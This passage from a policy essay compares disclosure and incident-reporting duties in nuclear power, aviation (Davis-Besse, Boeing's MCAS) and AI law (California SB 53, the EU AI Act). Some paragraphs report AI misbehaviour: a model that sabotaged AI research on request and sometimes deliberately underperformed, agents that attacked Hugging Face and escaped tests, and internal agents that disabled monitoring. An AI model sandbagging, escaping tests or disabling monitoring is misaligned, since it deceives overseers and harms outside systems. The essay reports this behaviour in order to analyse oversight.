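Part of the gap comes from the word "viewed", which FENOC never defined. A camera may pass over a nozzle without showing whether the nozzle leaks.

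### Why the NRC accepted it

The NRC resisted for three months. In late September it urged FENOC to consider shutting down early, and it remained unconvinced after several more letters and two slide presentations.

FENOC's main argument was a calculation that assumed every nozzle was sound in May 1996. A crack starting then would, in the worst case, take seven and a half years to reach a dangerous size, which meant late 2003, long after the planned shutdown. The arithmetic was correct, but the assumption depended on the 1996 inspection, in which staff had properly seen only 28 nozzles, by the expert's count. A crack that began in one of the others in early 1994 could have reached the dangerous size by the middle of 2001, before the NRC sent its bulletin.

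On 8 November Geisen showed NRC staff the inspection videos. Allen Hiser, who was there, testified that Geisen held the remote control and skipped around, and that in retrospect they had seen "the good portions". Geisen said he had played the whole 1996 tape. According to Hiser, Geisen showed none of the 2000 tape and told them it was even worse, which should have led somebody to ask to see it.

FENOC then offered to shut down on 16 February, inspect every nozzle and replace the head as soon as it could. The NRC agreed in early December, and wrote that the information in FENOC's letters was enough to justify running the plant until 16 February. In December 2002 the agency's inspector general reported that it had made this decision in large part to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. So the letters were not the only reason the NRC let the plant keep running, although the NRC later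 said that it would have closed the plant immediately if it had known about the leak.

In March 2002 workers found a hole in the reactor head by chance, when one of the cracked nozzles moved. The Justice Department described the hole as "pineapple-sized". Acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless lining about a quarter to three-eighths of an inch thick to hold in the pressurised water.

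The NRC had asked about cracks, but the worst damage was corrosion. A better questionnaire might have covered both, but only someone who already suspected corrosion would have written it. FENOC had the photographs, and the bulletin did ask for a description of the deposits. An accurate description would probably have led an expert to the corrosion, even though the bulletin had not anticipated it.

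### The penalties

In April 2005 the NRC proposed fines of $5.45 million, including $5 million for running the reactor with a leak. The legal maximum for that violation was about $75 million. Another $120,000 was for the two misleading letters, the most the law allowed. FENOC paid, and declined to address the allegation that it had acted wilfully. In January 2006 it agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution for lying to the government, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). The plant had stayed shut for two years, which probably cost its owner far more than the two payments combined.

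Individual blame was harder to establish. EHS Today's *Former FirstEnergy Employees Banished from Nuclear Industry* (2006) reported that the NRC had barred four former employees from the industry. A jury convicted Geisen on three counts of concealment and false statements, and acquitted Rodney Cook, the contractor who had coordinated the reply. Geisen said he had not known the statements were false, and the trial judge called it "a close case". He received four months of home confinement and three years of probation. An NRC licensing board heard much of the same evidence in 2009 and decided that the agency's staff had not proved that he knew the statements were false.

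The engineers always had an innocent explanation for the deposits. Joints above the head did leak, and the plant's reports in 1996, 1998 and 2000 all attributed the deposits to those leaks. People who believe a stain is harmless will describe it as "some accumulation" without feeling they are lying, so it matters that the duty in paragraph (a) doesn't depend on intent.

### The software Boeing added to the 737 MAX

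Boeing's case went wrong in a different way. The company gave the FAA a description that was roughly right, then changed the aircraft.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than older 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added a software function called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moves the horizontal tail to bring the nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing meant it for a rare kind of tight, high-speed turn, but made it much more powerful in 2016 after test flights showed similar handling problems at low speed.

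| | Original design | Design from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which it could act | About 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound | About 0.2 to 0.8, including speeds just after take-off |
| Signals needed to set it off | A steep nose angle and a high g-force | A steep nose angle |
| Furthest it could move the tail at one time | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

The angle came from a single sensor. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS could push the nose down, pause after the pilot corrected it, and push again.

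FAA rules prohibit designs in which a single fault can cause a catastrophe, so this one was permissible only if a false activation was classed as less than catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and stop it within seconds. A House of Representatives committee found in September 2020 that Boeing had evidence against this assumption. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

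The FAA's engineers did not get a proper account of the 2016 change either. The *Seattle Times* reported in March 2019 that the system safety assessment Boeing had given the agency described the 0.6-degree version. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had submitted no certification documents detailing the new version. The agency's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who decide how much training pilots need did not.

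### How MCAS disappeared from the manuals

The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group makes those training decisions. Boeing wanted the group to let pilots of older 737s switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. According to the House committee, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if simulator training was necessary. Southwest's first order was for 150 aircraft.

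Early in 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, Mark Forkner, asked the group to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual because it would operate only far outside normal flight, which was true of the original design. According to prosecutors, he and a colleague learned in November that MCAS now worked over a much wider range of speeds, and kept this from the group. The group deleted all mention of MCAS from its final report in July 2017, so airline manuals and training materials didn't mention it either (AIN, 2021).

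A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor. The Fifth Circuit's appeal ruling in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS. That explanation is too narrow, because the pilots would probably not have been in that position if MCAS had relied on two sensors.

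Better disclosure before 2018 might have prevented both crashes, but the second also shows that disclosure may not be enough. Within weeks of the first crash, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, and the FAA had ordered airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabilizer. That December, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software wasn't fixed, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

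### The reviews and the criminal case

In October 2019, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities reported that the FAA had not been sufficiently aware of MCAS, partly because the information it received was scattered across documents and groups, and nobody had assessed the function as a whole. The House committee was harsher, blaming faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency from its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA.

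According to AIN, Boeing's settlement with prosecutors includes an acknowledgment that other Boeing employees did inform other FAA officials about the wider range, which supports the panel's finding. Some officials at a regulator can therefore know something that the person making the decision does not. A disclosure duty has to name who receives the information, or a company can comply by telling someone who has no use for it.

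The Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* sets out most of the criminal case. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the Aircraft Evaluation Group. The same day, they agreed to defer prosecution in return for more than $2.5 billion. About $244 million of that was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. Boeing admitted responsibility for what its two technical pilots had done. But when prosecutors tried Forkner for fraud in 2022, the jury acquitted him. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers never properly told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat.

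Judge Reed O'Connor ruled in October 2022 that Boeing's conspiracy had directly harmed the people who died. In May 2024 the department said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the terms that December. The department then negotiated a deal not to prosecute. Fortune (2025) reports that Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion, covering fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality measures.

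O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He said that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026) but that he had no authority to refuse. The victims' families appealed. The Fifth Circuit ruled against them on 31 March 2026, holding that the victims' rights law did not let it review the merits of the dismissal. In May it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026). More than seven years after the second crash, no court has convicted anyone at Boeing over MCAS.

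### The 2020 Act

Congress changed the disclosure rules much faster. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law in December 2020. It directs the FAA to require "safety critical information" from anyone who holds or seeks a certificate for a large airliner design, even where the agency has delegated the checking to the manufacturer.

The Act lists much of the information that manufacturers must disclose. They must describe any system that commands a safety-critical function or changes the flight path without the crew's command, including how it can fail. They must disclose any poor handling that the aircraft would have without corrective software, and any failure they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic. They must also supply the related safety assessments. If new information, or a change in the design or analysis, would "materially alter" something already submitted,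 they must disclose that too. Flight manuals must explain the automatic systems and what to do when they malfunction.

MCAS would fall under several of these headings. The update duty would have covered the change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, even if Boeing thought it unimportant, because the number was in a document the FAA already had. This duty is clearly better than a general duty to report what matters. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to report any tools it adds to a model, or any filter it removes, after an outside tester has finished.

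The heading about hazardous and catastrophic failures would have been less useful because it covers failures that the manufacturer "anticipates or has concluded" would be that severe. Boeing's formal assessment had rated a false activation of MCAS as less severe.

A manufacturer that knowingly breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, the same amount as the discount Boeing had promised Southwest on each aircraft. Several violations could add up to more, but a company deciding whether to stay silent would have had up to $150 million at stake on Southwest's first order alone.

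### Who decides what is material

The legal test for materiality refers to a reasonable expert at the agency, but someone at the company has to apply it first. At Davis-Besse, the people applying it faced an expensive shutdown, and at Boeing, their employer had promised customers a cheap switch to the new aircraft. Without inventing anything, either group could choose the milder description or decide that an old one was still close enough.

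Broad duties can also lead a frightened company to send the regulator everything, which hides an important change just as a very long system card hides a bad result. The 737 MAX reviews suggest that scattered disclosure can do nearly as much damage as silence. A short signed list of everything that has changed since the last submission would help with both excessive disclosure and omission, because it is easy to read and leaving something out is hard to excuse.

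FENOC paid its first fine more than three years after workers found the hole, and prosecutors charged Boeing almost two years after the second crash. Late penalties can still deter other companies, and no one knows how many letters engineers have corrected for fear of section 50.9. But a penalty works best on someone who knows that a statement is false and expects the truth to come out, so it has less effect on an engineer who has persuaded himself that the deposits came from a leaking joint.

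The duty also gave the NRC no way to tell a complete letter from an incomplete one. Hiser discovered what FENOC had left out when he rewatched the inspection tapes in 2002, during the investigation, and saw far more boric acid than the company's letters had led him to expect.

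## Legal duties on what AI developers say about safety

No AI law goes as far as section 50.9 of the American nuclear rules in penalising material omissions. California and the European Union come closest. California makes large developers publish some facts about catastrophic risk and bans misleading statements about it. The EU expects a much fuller report, but mostly for a regulator rather than the public.

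| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer volunteer adverse facts? | Yes, but only a summary of assessments made under its own framework | Yes, all test results relevant to the risk, to the regulator |
| Must it state what evidence would have changed its conclusion? | No | Partly, by listing conditions under which its justification would fail |
| Who may see what it redacted? | Nobody automatically | The regulator, unless national security law forbids it |

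### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

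California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risk that a model used inside the company will bypass human oversight. But the developer sets the thresholds and decides what happens when a model reaches one.

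The developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the catastrophic risk assessments the developer made under its framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. Smaller frontier developers need to give only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

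A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. This partly fills the gap left by rules that apply only when a model is released. The public can't get these summaries through a records request.

The Act also prohibits developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, whereas an honest mistake is no defence under the nuclear rule.

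Suppose Heron's maker is a large developer. The Act would not cover Heron helping someone poison one person, because that falls far below the threshold for catastrophic risk. If the requests were about poisoning a city's water supply, the Act would apply, but the maker would have to summarise only the assessments it made under its framework. If the framework required only the test with 200 one-off requests, the maker could argue that the long conversations, in which Heron helped in 31 of 50 attempts, were separate research that it did not have to summarise.

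The ban on misleading statements would then matter more than the duty to report. A company that knew about the 31 failures would struggle to show that it was reasonable to publish "Heron refused all 200 requests" without mentioning them. But if it published only a vague summary of how Heron responds to such requests, a court would have less basis for finding that it had misled anyone.

The Act also does not require a developer to state what result would have changed its conclusion. A developer can define a threshold in its framework as "meaningful help to a novice" without giving the test scores that would show a model had reached it.

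Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. No official or outside reviewer routinely compares the two versions. The attorney general could demand the unredacted version in an investigation, but would first need a reason to investigate.

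Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the Act, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. According to the California Assembly, late amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Providers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements by other means.

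The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires signatories to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, by the time they put a model on the market. The report must include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", so Heron's maker could not leave out the long conversations just because its framework didn't require them.

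The provider must also explain how it ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's best performance and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human scores. It must describe the limits of its safeguards and the access it gave outside evaluators. The reports that Reed and colleagues graded lacked sample questions and a full account of elicitation. The Code now calls for both, though the public may never see them.

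Signatories must supply at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A random sample of five from Heron's 50 long conversations would include at least one failure more than 99% of the time. But if Heron failed in only 1% of conversations, five examples would include a failure about 5% of the time, and the AI Office would need about 300 examples for a 95% chance of seeing one. The Code lets the AI Office ask for more examples.

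The Code requires developers to say more than California does about what would have changed their conclusion. A signatory must justify in detail why the risk is acceptable and list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. At Davis-Besse, a similar rule should have made FENOC state that its case for waiting depended on every nozzle having been sound in 1996.

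A developer could still write that its justification would fail if users gained much better tools, without saying in advance how high a score in the original test would stop the release. Its framework must contain criteria for accepting risk, but the developer writes those too.

A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, serious incidents and near misses. If a signatory deliberately makes a change to a model that requires an update, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change. Congress imposed a similar duty on aircraft makers after the 737 MAX crashes. A signatory must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

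The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Signatories must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they don't have to publish one if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The AI Office therefore sees far more than California requires anyone to disclose, but for some models European readers are entitled to less than California readers.

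On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can require corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

*Article 91* lets the European Commission demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The provider risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. This is close to the nuclear rule's completeness requirement, but it applies to the provider's answers rather than to everything the provider knows. If the Commission asks about single requests, the provider might give a complete answer without mentioning long conversations.

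The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test a model itself or have independent experts do it. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. The AI Office may test a model only when the documents it has obtained are insufficient to assess compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risk. To use this power well, it needs people who can recognise a convincing but incomplete report. When the Code was published, the chairs who drafted its safety chapter recommended increasing the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and warned that no one there had the job of tracking the frontier of AI development.

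### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Illinois has also adopted an approach inspired by California's. Because both states build on SB 53, their rules are probably close to California's on the three questions: developers must disclose some results, but they have no general duty to name the evidence that would have changed a decision, and the public has no right to see redacted material.

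The federal FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but did not propose federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification. If Congress followed that advice, it could remove the state duties without replacing them.

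### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 made developers' safety frameworks binding. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment during large-scale internal use, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

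OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) contains the company's defence and most of the evidence against it. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that a High cybersecurity rating alone required the safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when a model had that level of cybersecurity ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods.

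OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had to rely on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. It was monitoring internal use of the model only after the fact. It judged that this monitoring would not adequately prevent harm if the framework did require safeguards against internal risks.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied with the law. According to the company, the model had completed its full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy in the substitute tests. The company said internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that judgement.

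The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not be sure, because an earlier and weaker model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not think the rule was ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading may be what its staff had always intended, and the company disclosed the problem itself. Its case is weaker on how it handled uncertainty. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but applied the associated safeguards because it could not rule that out. It also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, but there it treated the absence of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had used the cautious rule in both cases, it would have had to apply them.

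Outside testing by Apollo Research added some reason for caution. It found that the model was better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research when told to, averaging 0.88 out of 1, against 0.66 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. The model rarely acted deceptively, but it sometimes deliberately underperformed on knowledge questions, even when nobody had given it a goal that would explain this. Neither finding proves long-range autonomy, but substitute tests are a poor basis for ruling it out in a model that sometimes hides its ability.

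A court would have to decide what OpenAI's framework required before deciding whether OpenAI had broken it. Judges often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 contains no such rule. Its exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect OpenAI's account of its own compliance even if a judge preferred the Midas Project's reading.

The Act also lets developers rewrite a disputed sentence in their frameworks. If the change is material, they must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI said it would state its intended meaning more explicitly in a later version.

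California's attorney general would not say whether the office was investigating. In July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the state, OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards for those tests, used a testing environment with known weaknesses, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped.

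Bonta relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The attack on Hugging Face fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. The older laws also cover assurances about ordinary computer security, which may not involve a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Florida's attorney general had filed a complaint against OpenAI in June under a similar combination of deceptive-practices and nuisance law, mainly over harm to users.

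The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. "Fraudulent" covers more here than in ordinary fraud. The state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer believed them. Good faith is therefore a weaker defence than under SB 53.

The state needs statements specific enough to be misleading, such as "we monitor every test." "We take safety seriously" is probably too vague. If OpenAI's assurances covered only released products, the state will have trouble using them in a case about OpenAI's internal tests. If OpenAI said it monitored those tests and didn't, the case is much stronger.

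This law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a judge may count many violations. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. A large penalty against OpenAI would also depend on how the court counted violations.

A public nuisance is a condition that interferes with something a whole community has a right to, such as clean air or a clear road. The state must show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial cause of it. If the state succeeds, the judge can order OpenAI to remove the danger. This remedy suits a case about continuing risk better than a fine for past statements does.

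What OpenAI knew about its models will matter. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a nuisance ruling against three paint companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing it was dangerous. Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and tested them without adequate controls.

Causation can be hard to prove, however. In 2021 an Orange County judge rejected a nuisance claim against opioid manufacturers, partly because the local governments suing them had not shown that misleading marketing led to medically inappropriate prescriptions. OpenAI could also argue that an attack on one company's servers is a private injury, or that it has since removed the danger. The state answers that OpenAI's agents have attacked other systems too, and that its testing could endanger anything connected to the internet.

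*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's public response that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened safeguards and developed a way to identify agents acting against its instructions or goals, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office. Similar problems at other laboratories may show that the challenge is hard, but they don't rebut the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own controls.

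Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Using a company's admissions against it is normal in court, but it gives other developers a reason to say less. A clear duty to disclose weakens that reason, because staying silent then carries a legal risk too.

Bonta also says in the complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas for more information with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI may have had lawful reasons for withholding the rest. But even an attorney general with subpoena power could still be disputing redactions four months after the attack.

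### Whether disclosure should come first

The best argument for laws like SB 53 is that legislators don't yet know which safety measures to require. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but serious harm may come first if they wait. SB 53 lets developers design their own precautions and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. Government bodies are supposed to check what the developers say.

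The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute offers some support for this view. Outsiders could compare OpenAI's promise with its conduct only because the company had published a framework and a system card. They could do so within days of the release, and both sides could cite the same sentences.

SB 53 provides much weaker checks than the name "trust but verify" suggests. It doesn't require an independent audit or give an agency routine access to the underlying tests. It protects employees who report dangers, which may help, but only if someone comes forward. The EU's rules fit the description better, at least on paper. Ziosi and her co-authors accept that California needs stronger evaluation and better incident reporting, and call SB 53 only a first step.

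Some contributors have since moved to organisations affected by these laws. One writer now works for Anthropic, another works for the California office that receives the internal-risk summaries, and Dean Ball, an adviser, works for OpenAI. Their moves don't invalidate the argument, but readers should know about them.

Gallagher, who writes about the Midas Project's monitoring of developers, objects that checking compliance is of little use when companies write the standard they must meet. Gallagher's main example is the compliance framework that Anthropic published shortly before SB 53 took effect and keeps separate from its more detailed voluntary policy. The framework defines levels of risk but, Gallagher says, does not commit Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic had followed the framework without learning much about whether the models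 were safe.

A law that penalises broken promises but not weak ones gives developers an incentive to promise less. Although Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate, it still can't misdescribe that policy, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear.

A precise rule can still be a poor one. In August 2025, xAI's framework set a limit of 50% on how often a model could lie in a test called MASK. A week later, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the limit didn't apply because of the model's purpose. A later model met the limit with a score of 49%. Under SB 53, a regulator could now challenge the exception, but would have no power to decide that 49% was too high.

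Gallagher prefers a comparison with financial accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator supervises it. Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to set the best standards, and that technologists should lead. An independent technical board could meet part of his concern, since legislators wouldn't be choosing test scores. The board would still have to revise its standards quickly and avoid relying too heavily on AI companies for expertise.

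Stronger rules may also benefit the companies they regulate. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, now wanted California to go further. One expert said the change might help prevent a catastrophe but could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. A fixed cost per model would burden a small developer more than a large one, which is a reason to apply the heaviest duties only to the most dangerous models.

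Legislators could improve disclosure by requiring each developer to register its decision rules before testing, including what it will do if it has no adequate test. Legislators would not have to choose the thresholds themselves. Under this requirement, OpenAI would have had to decide how to treat uncertainty about long-range autonomy before it had a finished model to release.

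## Reporting failures once a system is running

A safety claim made before release is a prediction about how a system will behave in use, and later failures help test that prediction. Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot gives a dangerous answer in at most one of every million conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that means up to 100 dangerous answers a day. If users report 6% of them, the developer should receive no more than about six reports a day. Thirty genuine reports in one day would be very strong evidence against the claim.

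A day with no reports is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on the share of failures that users report. If the true failure rate were at the claimed limit and users reported 6% of failures, the chance of a day with no reports would be only 0.25%, so such a day would be good evidence that the rate is lower. If users reported only 0.1% of failures, the chance would be 90%, and a day with no reports would be very weak evidence.

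Near misses are evidence too. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and a misleading gauge led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was undamaged because it was running at 9% of full power and the operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, urged the company to warn other plants about the operators' mistake. The company had still not sent the warning by March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake with another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, which had been running at nearly full power.

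### Who has to report, and how fast

| What happened | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft accident or listed serious incident (US) | The operator, to the National Transportation Safety Board | Immediately; in writing within 10 days of an accident | Nobody may use the board's accident report in a damages suit |
| Aviation mistake or near miss (US) | Pilots, controllers and other staff, voluntarily, to NASA | 10 days to qualify for immunity | NASA removes names; the FAA waives some penalties |
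| Reactor emergency or serious fault | The plant's owner, to the NRC | 1, 4 or 8 hours by telephone; usually 60 days in writing | Employers may not punish staff who raise safety concerns |
| Serious and unexpected drug side effect | The drug company, to the FDA; doctors and patients may also report | 15 days for the company | The FDA keeps patients' and reporters' names confidential |
| Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction involving a medical device | The manufacturer, to the FDA; hospitals have separate duties | 30 days, or 5 working days if the danger needs urgent action | A report is not an admission of fault |

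European aviation law also covers smaller events. Pilots, controllers and engineers must report listed occurrences within 72 hours, and their employer then has 72 hours to tell the authority. The employer may not punish them for what they report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or gross disregard of an obvious risk.

Accidents also get an independent investigation. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the country where an accident happens is responsible for the investigation. The countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can send representatives. The investigators' sole objective is to prevent further accidents, and they do not assign blame. They should complete a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year. Indonesia met both deadlines after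 the Lion Air crash of October 2018.

Indonesia's final report also describes an incomplete incident report. The same 737 MAX had the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew regained control. The captain's log entry mentioned some of the warnings but omitted the control column's continuous stall warning and that the crew had switched off the motor that moves the tail. Mechanics therefore treated the problem as a more ordinary fault, and the aircraft took off again the next morning.

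NASA's confidential reporting system was created after a similar failure to pass on a warning. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning. The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and handed it to NASA the next year, because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

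Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call NASA's system the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that isn't a regulator. Pilots who report to it get only narrow immunity. The FAA will not fine or suspend a pilot who reports a violation within ten days if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and if the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years. The FAA can still record the violation if it learns of it from another source.

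The NRC introduced its immediate-notification rule, section 50.72, in 1980, the year after Three Mile Island. Under the version adopted in 2000, a plant has one hour to report a declared emergency, four hours to report an automatic shutdown of a running reactor, and eight hours to report that a main safety barrier is seriously degraded or that a fault could have disabled a safety function. The plant must report these events even if nobody is hurt. The written report, under section 50.73, gives the causes, the safety consequences, the corrective actions and any similar events at the same plant. The NRC publishes this report.

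Drug companies face a shorter deadline during trials. If a drug may have caused an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction, the company has seven days to tell the FDA. It has 15 days for other serious and unexpected reactions.

### What the older systems miss

Most drug side effects never reach the authorities. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reports with a fuller count of side effects. In the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often, but in the 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, a median of 85% still went unreported.

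A regulator can't correct for this by simply scaling up the reports. If 94% of cases go unreported, 100 reports would imply about 1,700 cases. But the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, which would imply between about 560 and 5,000 cases.

Counts of reports also lack a denominator. A drug with 500 reports of liver damage among ten million users has a tenth the reporting rate of a drug with 50 reports among 100,000 users, but it looks worse in a list of totals. Reports tend to rise after bad publicity, even if the drug has become no more dangerous. NASA warns that its own totals can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report.

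Fear of punishment also keeps reports down. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes confidentially and without penalty. According to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Mistakes had not become 60 times as common, so nearly all of them must have gone unreported before the law changed.

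Reports that reach a regulator may still not reach the people who need them. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that the FDA had let some device makers send reports to a database that doctors couldn't see. That database had received at least 1.1 million reports since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database showed 84 injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the hidden one held nearly 10,000. The FDA then ended the practice and released the data.

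### The rules for AI incidents

California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The deadlines are similar to those in medicine, but the definition is much narrower. It covers four kinds of event:

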